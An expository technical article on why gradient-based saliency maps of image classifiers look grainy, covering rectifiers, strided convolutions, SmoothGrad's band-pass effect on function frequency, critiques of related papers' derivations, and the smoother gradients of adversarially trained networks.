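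This experiment shows high function frequency, since the image changes while the pixel stays the same. High function frequency can also produce grain across a map. Suppose a network has one rectifier at each position, which outputs the amount by which the brightness exceeds 0.5, and the class score is the sum of these outputs. Along a row of sky where the brightness rises slowly from 0.4 to 0.6, the gradient is 0 up to the midpoint and 1 after it, so a slow change in the photograph becomes a sharp edge in the map. If the brightness instead varies slightly around 0.5, the gradient switches between 0 and 1 each time the brightness crosses 0.5. A real network has many thousands of rectifiers with different thresholds, so these switches can occur almost anywhere.

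Mehrpanah and colleagues tested this explanation by training networks with a smoother version of the rectifier, called softplus:

softplus(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)).

The parameter β sets how sharp the bend is, and the function approaches the ordinary rectifier as β grows. With softplus at β = 0.9, the gradient in the sky example would rise only from 0.48 to 0.52 along the row.

The researchers trained plain convolutional networks on small pictures of clothing, on CIFAR-10 (32-by-32 photographs in ten classes), and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the larger ImageNet dataset, at two resolutions. Within each of these four image sets, the networks differed only in β and the random seed, with ten seeds for each setting. The expected frequency of the input gradient rose with β on all four image sets. On the larger Imagenette photographs, it was 0.390 with ordinary rectifiers and 0.202 with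 β = 0.9, on the researchers' scale.

The researchers changed the activation function before training, so the smoother networks may also have learned different things. They tried to limit this by stopping each network's training when it reached a set validation accuracy, which was only 60% for Imagenette. Without this cap, after about 200 epochs, the smoother networks were less accurate and the trend in the spectra was less clear but went in the same direction. As well as rectifiers, batch normalisation (a common step that rescales each layer's values during training) added considerably to the high-frequency end of the spectrum. Changing the network's depth had little effect.

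### The spectral-tail theorem

Mehrpanah and colleagues link function frequency to spatial frequency using a theorem about rates of decay. Informally, for images with strongly correlated pixels, how fast the network's power falls off at very high function frequencies determines how fast the gradient's power falls off at very high spatial frequencies. The theorem doesn't predict what happens at low or middle frequencies.

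The proof replaces the trained network with a kernel model, in which an image's score is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images. In theory, very wide networks behave roughly like this, and with rectifiers the similarity function has a sharp peak, much like e^(−|d|), where d is the difference between two inputs. The proof then proceeds as follows:

1. Keep a single training image, and treat it and the image to be explained as smooth curves of brightness along a row.
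2. Assume that the two curves cross at some position τ*.
3. Near the crossing, approximate the difference between them by a straight line, α(τ − τ*). Moving a distance of 1 along the row now changes d by α.
4. The slope of e^(−|d|) jumps at d = 0, so the gradient jumps at τ*. A jump in the response to pixel values has become a jump across the image, with the same rate of decay at high frequencies.

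Additional crossings raise the tail without changing how quickly it decays. A similarity function with a rounded peak, such as e^(−d²), produces no jump.

Much of this depends on comparing the two images position by position. If similarity depends on the ordinary distance between whole images, as in e^(−‖x − x′‖), the gradient is a multiple of x − x′ and passes smoothly through zero where the curves cross, so a sharp kernel of this kind would not produce the jump. Mehrpanah and colleagues advise caution about the kernel approximation, and their trained networks are better evidence for the link than the proof.

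### Vision transformers

Transformers usually have no max pooling, and many use GELU, a smooth activation function, instead of rectifiers. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that transformers' gradients are smoother because the models lack both pooling and strides. But the step that turns 16-by-16-pixel patches into tokens is a convolution with a 16-by-16 kernel and a stride of 16. It multiplies each pixel only by the weights for that pixel's position in the patch, which can leave a pattern in the gradient that repeats every 16 pixels. In an image 224 pixels wide, this pattern has frequencies of 14 cycles per image and multiples of 14.

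The choice of activation function seems to matter less here. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the same transformer with rectifiers and with GELU, and the expected frequency of the plain gradient was slightly lower with rectifiers (0.239 against 0.248). Their theory predicts the opposite. They suggest that a transformer may correspond to a different kind of kernel.

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, trace part of the grain to attention and other operations whose weights depend on the input. They write a transformer layer as

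F(X) = L(X)X + B,

where L(X) is a linear operation that the layer chooses on the basis of its input X, and B is a constant. In an attention layer, for example, L(X) contains the attention weights. The product rule splits the derivative into two parts. One is L(X) itself, which they call the effective transformation. The other, the operator variation, is the change in L(X) caused by a small change in X, applied to X.

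The second part can be far larger than the first. Suppose a layer multiplies its single input x by 1 + 0.01 sin(1000x). The multiplier stays between 0.99 and 1.01, so the layer changes its input by at most 1%. But the operator variation is 10x cos(1000x), which near x = 1 swings between about −10 and +10 as x changes by a few thousandths.

The DAVE method discards the operator variation. This would not help with a plain network of convolutions and rectifiers, because its operator variation is already zero. A rectifier multiplies its input by 0 or 1, and a small enough change to the input doesn't change that multiplier. The grain in such a network must be in the effective transformation.

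Wróbel and colleagues find that a transformer's effective transformation also contains grid-like artefacts, which they attribute to the patches and to the way attention routes information. To reduce these artefacts, they rotate the photograph by up to 20 degrees either way, add a little random noise, compute the map and rotate the map back. They then average 50 such maps. Because the artefacts stay fixed to the pixel grid, averaging blurs them but keeps patterns that move with the animal. Finally, they multiply the average by the photograph.

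Wróbel and colleagues tested how often the highest point of a map fell on the object. On a standard transformer, DAVE scored 60%, compared with 33% for gradient times input and 58% for the best competing method. They also removed pixels from least to most important, which should keep the classifier's confidence high for longer if the map is good. DAVE did best on both transformers they plotted. The second test is more informative about faithfulness, since a classifier may rely on the background. But both results are for the complete procedure, so they don't show that the operator variation alone is uninformative. The full derivative still correctly describes how the score responds to a tiny change. They deliberately leave part of it out because they want to explain the operation that the network applied to this image.

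### A pattern from the architecture can still be real

Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the grain faithfully reflects the network or comes from "essentially meaningless local variations" in the derivatives. Both readings can be partly right, because an exact derivative can still be of little use.

In the 16-by-16 example, raising a bottom-right pixel by 0.1 lowers the total output by 0.1, and raising any of its three neighbours by 0.1 increases it by 0.1. The alternating gradient therefore describes this function correctly. The stride caused the pattern, but the stride is part of the classifier, so the pattern isn't an error of the attribution method. Likewise, the gradient of an untrained network correctly describes the network's sensitivities, even though they are useless for recognising anything.

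A derivative may hold only for very small changes. Suppose a max pooling window contains the values 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49. The output's derivative is one for the first value and zero for the others, which is exactly right for changes smaller than 0.01. If we set the first value to zero, the output falls only to 0.50, because a neighbour takes its place. If we instead raise the second value by 0.03, the output rises by 0.02, although its derivative for that value was zero. Neighbouring values in photographs are often this close, so the exact position of a bright pixel in a gradient map may reveal little about how covering that pixel would change the output.

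### Irrelevant features and the random patch

Another explanation, from Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, is that maps are noisy because networks don't filter out irrelevant features. A rectifier passes on any feature with a positive input, whether or not it helps to identify the class, and the gradient flows back through the same rectifier to the pixels that feed into it.

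Researchers tested whether a map can highlight something uninformative by covering the upper-left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10-by-10 patch of random pixel values. Since the patch never varied, it contained no information about the class. A network trained on the patched images reached 73.1% test accuracy, compared with 74.6% for one trained on the originals. The first network's gradient maps were clearly nonzero on the patch. The researchers counted only the inner 8 by 8 pixels, because the first layer's 3-by-3 filters mix the patch's border with the photograph.

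Kim and colleagues conclude that gradient maps can be untruthful, which is true if a map is supposed to show which pixels help to distinguish the classes. But a nonzero derivative on the patch means that slightly altering the patch would change the score, so the map correctly shows the network's sensitivity.

The training loss also did little to penalize this sensitivity, because the patch never changed. In a linear classifier with a separate weight for each patch pixel, plain gradient descent can only add multiples of the patch to those weights, so in every other direction they keep their random starting values. The gradient map would show this leftover randomness as speckle, even though the patch adds the same amount to the score of every image. A new random patch for each image would have been a harder test, because responding to the patches would then have caused more training errors.

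Their other experiments come closer to ordinary photographs. The researchers outlined the object in each of 100 images, then blocked activations inside the network in random order. Blocking activations on the object reduced the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class more than blocking activations in the background did. Yet judging by eye, they found that the filters let background features through about as readily as object features. They also observed that small background gradients in the upper layers grew as the backward pass multiplied them at each layer.

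They then removed the pixels each map ranked highest in every image, retrained the network from scratch and measured its accuracy. A lower area under the accuracy curve means the map found more informative pixels. On CIFAR-10, the plain gradient scored 0.5568 and a random ranking scored 0.5562, so the gradient was no better than chance at picking out the pixels that matter for learning the classes. Because a retrained network can learn from whatever evidence is left, this test measures the information in the images, not what the original network used.

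Their remedy, Rectified Gradient, passes the gradient back through a unit only if the unit's activation times its gradient exceeds a threshold. It scored 0.5385 on the same test and assigned the least attribution to the random patch. This supports the idea that much of the grain passes through units that contribute little, though Kim and colleagues note that their patch experiment doesn't imply that all of it does.

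### Predicting the score without the fine grain

If the grain were only noise, the gradient should predict changes in the score just as well without it. Muzellec and colleagues tested this using the linear (first-order Taylor) approximation that the gradient provides,

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε · ∇f(x),

where ε is a small change to the image. They removed the gradient's high frequencies at a series of cut-offs and compared the prediction error with that of the full gradient.

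Even after heavy filtering, the error stayed close to the original. As controls, the researchers replaced the gradient with zeros, a shuffled copy of itself or uniform noise, and all three did worse. On ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, zeros and the shuffled gradient gave about ten times the error of the most heavily filtered gradient. Smooth blobs at random positions also gave at least twice the error of the most heavily filtered gradient. The researchers conclude that the high-frequency content is uninformative and can be considered noise.

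This conclusion depends on how they changed the images, but they report only the size of the changes, ε, and not their spatial pattern. By the chain rule, the part of the gradient at 50 cycles affects the prediction only if the change contains a wave of 50 cycles. For example, the linear classifier with the weights 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 has half its power at 4 cycles, and a low-pass filter that removes this half turns its gradient into a row of ones.

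| Change to the image | Actual change in score | Full gradient | Filtered gradient | Zeros | Shuffled: 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels +0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| First four pixels +0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Alternating +0.1 and −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Brightening the first four pixels gives the same ordering as the experiment. The filtered gradient does as well as the full one, and the zeros and the shuffled copy do worse. But half of this classifier's sensitivity is to fine stripes, and the last row shows that the filtered gradient misses that half completely.

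The changes in the experiment were probably fairly smooth too. If they had been independent noise at every pixel, they would have contained all frequencies equally, and the mean squared error would have grown in proportion to the gradient power that the filter removed. The filtered gradient could then have beaten the zeros by a factor of ten only if nearly all of the original gradient's power lay below the cut-off, and then there would have been little high-frequency contamination to remove. The test supports ignoring the grain when predicting the effect of smooth changes, but finding out whether the grain is noise would require repeating it with fine-grained changes.

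### Removing the checkerboard

Herdt and colleagues tested whether removing the checkerboard improved the maps. Besides averaging the backward gradient, they tried two methods that alter the network. One runs each strided convolution on four shifted copies of its input and averages the outputs. The other replaces each strided convolution with two stride-1 convolutions and a smooth downsampling step between them, and trains these to reproduce the original layer's output. Neither method changes the first strided layer.

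They computed maps in the hidden layers with DeepLIFT, which passes back the differences between a network's activations on the photograph and on a reference image. The table gives the average change in insertion and deletion scores for the networks trained on ImageNet, along with the accuracy of one of them, ResNet-34.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ResNet-34 accuracy |
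|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | – | 73.3% |
| Trained replacement layers | 2.14% higher | 11.8% higher | 73.1% |
| Averaged backward pass | 0.84% higher | 16.2% higher | 73.3% |
| Averaged forward pass | 7.02% lower | 44.2% higher | 53.3% |

Removing the checkerboard slightly improved insertion scores in two of the three cases and worsened deletion scores in all three. Herdt and colleagues suggest that strides give some pixels more influence than others in the original network, so it may rely on fewer pixels, whereas the replacement layers use pixels more evenly.

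The averaged backward pass is the most useful comparison because it changes the map but not the network's predictions, so its worse deletion score can't be due to a different classifier. The worse score suggests that the checkerboard contained some correct information about which positions the network depends on, and that averaging removed it.

The percentages make the loss look bigger than it is. On ResNet-50, the best deletion score was 0.044 and the best insertion score 0.706. At those levels, the trained replacement would worsen deletion by about 0.005 and improve insertion by about 0.015. Sharper maps tend to score better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion, so part of the trade-off may come from the tests.

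Herdt and colleagues also randomised the weights of ResNet-34 layer by layer, starting from the output. The scores generally got worse as more layers were randomised, so the maps depend on what the network has learned. But even with all the weights random, the maps scored slightly better on deletion than random noise, which suggests that the architecture alone makes the output depend more on some pixels than on others.

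## How does averaging over noisy inputs decide what a map shows?

SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of a photograph, which smooths the classifier's response to changes in pixel values rather than the finished map. It therefore directly affects function frequency. The noise scale s (the standard deviation of the added noise) determines which function frequencies remain after averaging.

### One pixel value

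We write f(x) for the class score when one pixel has value x, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and all other pixels are fixed. We can express f as a sum of waves of the form a·sin(2πwx), where a is the wave's amplitude and w is its function frequency, the number of cycles it completes as the pixel goes from black to white.

Differentiating this wave gives

2πw · a·cos(2πwx).

The factor 2πw comes from the chain rule. If two waves have the same height and one has ten times the frequency of the other, it is ten times as steep.

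SmoothGrad then adds random noise n to x and averages. By the addition formula for cosines,

cos(2πw(x + n)) = cos(2πwx) cos(2πwn) − sin(2πwx) sin(2πwn).

Gaussian noise is as likely to be positive as negative, so the last term averages to zero. The average of cos(2πwn) is a standard integral, exp(−2π²s²w²). The averaged derivative is therefore

2πw · exp(−2π²s²w²) · a·cos(2πwx).

The factor 2πw grows with frequency while the exponential shrinks, so the product is small at both extremes. It is largest when 1 − 4π²s²w² = 0, or w = 1/(2πs). SmoothGrad is therefore a band-pass filter on function frequency, and the noise scale s sets the peak, at 8.0 cycles for s = 0.02 and 1.6 cycles for s = 0.1. Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the best maps. Noise in that range puts the peak between 1.6 and 0.8 cycles.

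Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour derive this filter for gradient methods in general. They prove that taking the gradient amplifies high function frequencies and that random perturbations of the input weaken them. The second proof assumes that the noise has a probability density, as Gaussian noise does, so it doesn't cover masks that switch a pixel between its own value and black. Averaging a wave over just two points can leave a fast wave as strong as a slow one.

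### A slow component and a fast one

Suppose the score has a slow component with w = 1 and amplitude 1, and a fast one with w = 10 and amplitude 0.2. Both rise most steeply when the pixel is mid-grey, at x = 0.5.

| Noise scale | Slope from the slow component | Slope from the fast component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 0.02 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| 0.1 | 5.2 | about 0 |

The fast component changes the score by at most 0.2 in either direction, yet it supplies two thirds of the plain gradient. At s = 0.02, about five steps on the usual 0–255 pixel scale, the fast and slow components contribute almost equally. At s = 0.1, the fast component no longer contributes.

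All three rows are correct, but each applies to a different size of change. Brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.06 through the slow component and 0.12 through the fast one. Brightening it by 0.05 raises the score by 0.31 through the slow component, while the fast one adds nothing because it has risen and fallen back. The averaged derivative equals the slope of the least-squares line through the scores of the noisy copies. A larger noise scale therefore gives a map of how the score responds to larger changes.

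The noise scale can even change the sign of the total slope. At a pixel value of 0.55 instead of 0.5, the fast component is falling while the slow one still rises. The total slope is −6.6 without noise, +0.2 at s = 0.02 and +4.9 at s = 0.1.

### Many pixels and few samples

The peak at 1/(2πs) applies to noise on one pixel, but SmoothGrad adds noise to all of them at once. Suppose a component of the score depends on the sum of 100 pixel values and completes one cycle whenever the sum rises by 1. Along any single pixel, it has a low frequency of w = 1, and noise of s = 0.1 on that pixel alone would leave 82% of its slope. Independent noise on all 100 pixels gives their sum a standard deviation of 10s, which weakens the component as if its frequency were 10. At s = 0.1, almost none of the slope remains. In a real map, the noise therefore filters combinations of pixels, and the one-pixel formula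 is only a rough guide to which frequencies remain.

The formula also assumes infinitely many noisy copies. With 50 copies at s = 0.1, the fast component in the example leaves a random slope of about 1.3, compared with 5.2 from the slow component. If each pixel had its own fast component, these remainders would differ from pixel to pixel and look like speckle. Halving the remainders takes four times as many copies, which is consistent with the small improvement Smilkov and colleagues saw beyond 50.

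### Contradictory rankings

If the slow component belongs to one pixel and the fast component to another, SmoothGrad ranks the fast pixel first at noise scales below about 0.019 and the slow pixel first at larger ones, even though the classifier and photograph are the same. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that people may be tempted to adjust the noise until a map looks the way they think it should, and that a map from a single band can mislead.

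They also measured how much maps change with the noise scale, using SmoothGrad-Squared, a variant that squares every derivative before averaging. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they compared the noise-free map with maps at other noise scales, using cosine similarity (which is 1 for maps with the same pattern). The classifier's uncertainty about a photograph did not clearly correlate with how much its maps changed, so a confident prediction does not guarantee a stable map.

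Mehrpanah and colleagues prefer squared derivatives because signed ones can cancel when averaged. On a ResNet-50, they found pixels whose SmoothGrad value changed sign between noise levels. If that value varies continuously with the noise scale, it must be zero at some scale in between, where the map would show the pixel as irrelevant. The problem is worse for a pixel whose value sits exactly at the crest of a symmetrical wave in the score. The derivatives on either side have opposite signs, so they cancel at every noise scale, even if the wave is very tall.

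### Squared gradients do not fade in the same way

For SmoothGrad-Squared, Mehrpanah and colleagues derive another band-pass filter, w²·exp(−8π²s²w²). They use it to prove that rankings can contradict each other, in a simple case where each pixel's response has a single frequency. A sine wave also has a single frequency, so it is a fair test of the formula.

The squared derivative of a·sin(2πwx) is 4π²w²a²·cos²(2πwx), which equals 2π²w²a²·[1 + cos(4πwx)]. The cosine now has frequency 2w, so averaging over the noise multiplies it by exp(−8π²s²w²):

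2π²w²a² · [1 + exp(−8π²s²w²)·cos(4πwx)].

The exponential from the paper's formula applies only to the cosine here. The 1 stays because squares are never negative and so can't cancel. As the noise grows, the average approaches 2π²w²a², half the squared slope at the steepest point of the wave.

The table applies this to the slow and fast pixels, each at its steepest point. The paper's formula is scaled to match the exact average when there is no noise.

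| Noise scale | Slow pixel, exact | Fast pixel, exact | Slow pixel, paper's formula | Fast pixel, paper's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.5 | 157.9 | 39.5 | 157.9 |
| 0.02 | 38.9 | 82.3 | 38.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 28.7 | 79.0 | 17.9 | about 0 |

In the exact averages, the fast pixel has a larger attribution than the slow one at every noise scale, although the formula predicts that the slow pixel's attribution becomes the larger one as noise increases.

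Noise can still reverse rankings of squared gradients, but in the opposite direction, by making the fast component more prominent. If the fast pixel's value is at a crest, its derivative is zero without noise, so the slow pixel ranks first. At s = 0.02, the noisy copies land on the steep sides of the wave, and the fast pixel's average rises to 75.6, compared with 38.9 for the slow pixel.

The discrepancy comes from one step in the paper's appendix. The appendix defines a smoothed gradient, a weighted sum of derivatives at different inputs. It then equates the average squared derivative over noisy copies of one photograph with the total energy of this smoothed gradient over all possible inputs. But averaging derivatives before squaring them can give a different result from squaring them first. If the derivative is +12 on half of the noisy copies and −12 on the other half, its average square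 is 144 and the square of its average is 0.

Squaring a sum gives the squares of its terms plus the cross products between them. The two quantities agree only if the cross products cancel, which requires the derivatives at different inputs to be uncorrelated, and if the average at this photograph is typical of all inputs. But uncorrelated derivatives contain every function frequency equally, so the formula then gives the same result at every noise scale and the band-pass effect disappears.

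The result for the plain gradient does not have this problem, because differentiation and averaging act on each wave separately. SmoothGrad-Squared maps of real networks do vary with the noise scale, as Mehrpanah and colleagues show for ResNet-50, but this variation must have other causes. For example, a classifier's score may fluctuate rapidly close to a photograph and be nearly flat farther away, whereas a sine wave oscillates everywhere.

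### Choosing an optimal noise scale

Mehrpanah and colleagues choose the noise scale automatically instead of leaving it to the user. They look for the filter that best matches the classifier's power spectrum, measured by cosine similarity. That spectrum can't be computed directly, so they estimate the match with the squared-gradient formula. They sum the squared map over all pixels, multiply the total by s to the power 5/2, and pick the noise scale that gives the largest product. They can do this for a whole dataset, a single image or a single pixel. The "optimal" scale is the one that extracts the most information about the classifier, whether or not a person would find that information relevant.

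At the chosen scale, the total squared gradient is falling at a rate that would cut it by a factor of about 5.7 each time the noise doubled. The sine wave never reaches that rate of decline, because its average settles at a constant and the product keeps growing. The exponent of 5/2 is also questionable, because the paper drops a factor of s from the strength of the Gaussian filter. Keeping that factor would change the exponent to 3/2, which would generally favour a smaller noise scale.

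The peaks that the researchers find in practice may have more to do with the classifier's confidence than with function frequency. They explain the logarithm of the predicted class's probability instead of its raw score. The gradient of this logarithm is a weighted sum of differences between the gradients of the class scores, and the weights add up to 1 minus the probability. If noise lowers the probability from 0.999 for the clean photograph to 0.5, the sum of the weights rises from 0.001 to 0.5, a 500-fold increase. The squared gradient could therefore rise steeply with moderate noise and fall again once the noise obscures the photograph.

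The researchers increased the noise until the classifier's uncertainty stopped rising as expected and called the level just before that point 1.0, so the noise scales in these experiments aren't fractions of the pixel range. They had expected uncertainty to keep growing towards its maximum, but on ImageNet it began to fall. They suggest that such noisy images are too unlike the training data and that their larger pixel values inflate the class scores. When searching for the optimal scale, they also faded the photograph as they added noise, to keep the overall magnitude of the input stable, so part of the change between scales may come from the fading.

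### SpectralLens and ArgLens

SpectralLens averages SmoothGrad-Squared maps over all noise scales from 0 to 1 instead of picking one. Mehrpanah and colleagues intend this to represent every frequency band fairly, so that the result no longer depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

Averaging over noise scales removes that choice but not the preference for fast components. If we average the exact squared values in the example over noise scales from 0 to 1 in pixel units, the slow pixel gets 21.7 and the fast one 79.7. Averaging the signed derivatives over the same scales gives 1.25 and 0.25, which is exactly the 5-to-1 ratio of their amplitudes. This works because the average of 2πw·exp(−2π²s²w²) over a wide range of s is nearly the same for every w, except for very slow waves. However, signed derivatives of components with opposite slopes can cancel, and a pixel at a crest would still get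 zero.

ArgLens records the noise scale at which each pixel's squared average is largest. Mehrpanah and colleagues interpret a low scale as a sign that fast oscillations dominate the pixel's attribution, making it less robust to noise, and a high scale as a sign of a stable feature. In one of their animal photographs, the classifier relied on the nose, and in another on an eye. In both cases, ArgLens gave that part a lower function frequency than the rest of the head. Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that these parts are more stable features for the classifier.

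This interpretation is hard to justify with the formula. For any fixed frequency w, w²·exp(−8π²s²w²) only falls as s increases, so every pixel would peak at zero noise. Restoring the missing factor of s moves the peak to s = 1/(4πw), which is lower for faster waves. But the exact average for a sine wave is largest at zero noise if the pixel's value is at a steep point of the wave, and keeps rising with the noise if it is at a crest. Fast and slow pixels alike could therefore get either a very low or a very high ArgLens value.

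ArgLens still correctly reports the noise level at which the output is most sensitive to a pixel, but interpreting that level as a frequency needs separate evidence. The researchers limit comparisons to pixels within one photograph. For example, a clear sky can give low-frequency maps at many noise levels, and they caution against comparing these maps with the low-frequency background of a car photograph.

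### Insertion and deletion results

Mehrpanah and colleagues tested these choices on 10,000 ImageNet photographs by removing or inserting single pixels. The table gives deletion scores (lower is better), with margins of error of roughly 0.01. Both versions of Integrated Gradients leave out the usual multiplication by the photograph.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.179 | 0.213 |
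| SmoothGrad-Squared, noise at 10% of the pixel range | 0.157 | 0.209 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, optimal noise for each image | 0.187 | 0.170 |
| SpectralLens | 0.169 | 0.149 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Integrated Gradients, squared | 0.168 | 0.186 |
| RISE | 0.174 | 0.298 |
| Occlusion | 0.237 | 0.331 |

No single method of setting the noise scale was best on both networks. On ResNet-50, the fixed scale beat the optimal one, while on the transformer it did worse than both alternatives. On Food101, a collection of food photographs, choosing the scale for each image adapted better to the data than using the fixed scale.

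Squaring seems to improve insertion scores more than deletion scores. On the transformer, it barely changed SmoothGrad's deletion score but raised its insertion score from 0.230 to 0.375. Using the optimal noise scale raised the insertion score to 0.412, the same as RISE's. For Integrated Gradients, squaring raised the insertion score from 0.227 to 0.401. Multiplying by the photograph made the deletion scores worse on both networks, with or without squaring.

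These comparisons probably overstate the benefit of squaring before averaging. The researchers ranked pixels by the negative of the plain gradient because their general formula for it starts with a minus sign. That sign comes from how they define one part of the Fourier transform, and it cancels for an actual wave, whose averaged slope is positive where the wave rises. If three pixels have averaged derivatives of +5, −1 and 0, their ranking puts the −1 first and the +5 last, whereas any ranking by size puts the +5 first. Squaring therefore both discards the signs and prevents cancellation between noisy copies. Ranking pixels by the absolute value of the averaged gradient would separate these effects, but the comparisons don't include it.

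The tests also favor some frequencies over others. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that removing patches instead of single pixels acts as another low-pass filter, this time across the image. When they repeated the ResNet-50 test with patches of up to 7 by 7 pixels, the trends held.

### Function frequency and spatial frequency

The band-pass filter acts on function frequencies, and it can leave a map's spatial frequency unchanged. For example, the linear classifier with alternating weights has a striped gradient, and averaging over noisy copies of the image doesn't change the stripes because noise in the image doesn't affect that gradient. For the same reason, SmoothGrad can't remove a checkerboard caused only by a strided convolution.

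Averaging can even make a map finer. Take a row of eight equally bright pixels and a score with the same slow and fast components, each now responding to a pattern across the row. One pattern brightens all the pixels together, and the other is an alternating stripe. We scale both patterns to length one so that the noise affects them equally. Suppose also that both components rise most steeply at this brightness.

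| Fast component responds to | Slow component responds to | Gradient without noise | Gradient at s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stripes | overall brightness | 6.7, −2.2, 6.7, −2.2, … | 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, … |
| overall brightness | stripes | 6.7, 2.2, 6.7, 2.2, … | 1.8, −1.8, 1.8, −1.8, … |

In the upper case, the noise removes the stripes. In the lower case, it removes the constant part instead, so the stripes' share of the gradient's total power rises from 20% to 100%.

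Real classifiers seem closer to the upper case. Mehrpanah and colleagues looked at SmoothGrad maps of photographs at increasing noise levels and judged by eye that high function frequencies tended to occur with high spatial frequencies. A plausible reason is that photographs contain little power at high spatial frequencies, so a classifier that uses fine texture must react strongly to small amounts of it.

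In follow-up work, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues averaged the expected frequency over 1,000 images and found that SmoothGrad lowered it from 0.390 to 0.286 on a plain convolutional network with rectifiers, trained on Imagenette. It fell only from 0.263 to 0.247 on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and from 0.222 to 0.221 on a vision transformer. The link between the two kinds of frequency was therefore strong in the plain convolutional network and nearly absent in the vision transformer. The spectral-tail theorem concerns only the very highest frequencies, so it can't predict the size of these drops.

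In the same study, when softplus replaced the rectifiers in the plain convolutional network, SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency only from 0.202 to 0.196. We would expect this if the rectifiers had caused most of the grain that averaging can remove. Integrated Gradients also averages gradients, but its expected frequency on the network with rectifiers was 0.396, slightly above that of the plain gradient. Averaging along a single line may not smooth out oscillations in other directions, and the edges that the method brings in from the photograph may also raise the frequency.

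Evidence from training with noise is mixed. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images also made gradient maps look cleaner, and that combining this with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues found that Gaussian noise during training had a negligible effect on the high-frequency end of the gradient's spatial spectrum. Differences in networks and noise levels may explain the disagreement, but a map can also look cleaner while its highest frequencies stay the same, for instance if the grain moves from the background onto the object.

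## Do fine-grained maps pick out unstable features?

A gradient map can look speckled because the map is unstable, meaning that it changes a lot when the input barely changes. It can also look speckled because the classifier relies on unstable features, which are image patterns whose effect on the prediction can be reversed by a very small change to the input. Either problem can occur without the other.

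### Unstable maps and unstable features

Suppose a classifier divides a row of eight pixels into four neighbouring pairs and takes the larger value in each pair, as max pooling does. It labels the row "bright" if these four values add up to more than 1. A row that alternates between 0.51 and 0.50 scores 2.04, and its input gradient alternates between 1 and 0. If we lower the first pixel of each pair by 0.01 and raise the second by 0.01, the score stays at 2.04 but the 1s and 0s in the gradient swap places. The map changes at every pixel even though the evidence is stable. To change the label, we would have to darken every pixel by about a quarter of the full range.

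*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes the opposite case in a simple model. Each input has one feature that matches the class 95% of the time and many weak features that lean only slightly towards it. For example, 10,000 weak features might each average +0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature gives the right class 51% of the time, but the average of all of them gives it 99.9%. If an attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class, the average is wrong 99.9% of the time.

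The classifier that takes this average is linear, so its gradient is the same for every input and the map is stable. The map also isn't fine-grained, because all 10,000 weights are equal. If the features were pixels whose class averages alternated in sign, the gradient would alternate too, but the classifier would be just as accurate and just as vulnerable.

For small changes, the two problems correspond to slope and curvature. Changing every pixel by at most ε changes the score by at most about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Features are unstable when this product is large compared with the predicted class's lead, even for a tiny ε. Rearranging the map's pixels doesn't change the sum, but it can turn a smooth map into a speckled one.

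The stability of the map depends instead on how fast the gradient changes. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, work this out for a network with a single unit, f(x) = H(w·x). When the input moves from x to x′, the gradient changes by at most

max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖,

where H″ is the curvature of the unit's response and ‖ ‖ means ordinary length. H″ is zero for a linear classifier. For a rectifier it doesn't exist at the bend, so this limit doesn't apply there.

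In photographs, both problems can produce fine grain. Tiny differences between neighbouring pixels can determine which of them gets a large derivative, as in the row of pairs. Unstable features may be fine-grained because photographs have little power at high spatial frequencies. If a texture of 50 cycles per image has an amplitude of 0.01, an attacker can invert it without changing any pixel by more than 0.02. Inverting a broad contrast with an amplitude of 0.3 takes changes of up to 0.6.

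Smooth maps can be unstable too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises attacks that alter a photograph almost imperceptibly and leave the prediction nearly the same, but change the map substantially. These attacks work on Grad-CAM as well as on plain gradients.

### Gradients after adversarial training

In adversarial training, an inner loop searches for the small change to each training image that raises the loss most, and the network learns from the altered images. Features that such a change can reverse become much less useful. If these features cause the grain in attribution maps, adversarial training should reduce it.

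Tsipras and colleagues compared the gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes such as "dog" and "bird". To the eye, the standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other features that people notice. The researchers did nothing to the gradients except clip and rescale them for display, so the difference came from the networks. They described these experiments as exploratory.

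*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) later found the same contrast using randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its outputs over noisy copies of the input. Altering photographs step by step along the smoothed network's gradient produced recognisable parts of the target class, whereas following a standard network's gradient only added grain. These features tended to be scattered across the picture at low noise and to form a single coherent object at high noise. The smoothed gradient was an average over noisy copies, as in SmoothGrad, but the researchers had also trained the underlying network on noisy images.

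*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) extended the comparison to Swin, a family of vision transformers with smooth activation functions. Again, the standard versions' gradients looked like noise, while the robust versions' gradients resembled the photographs.

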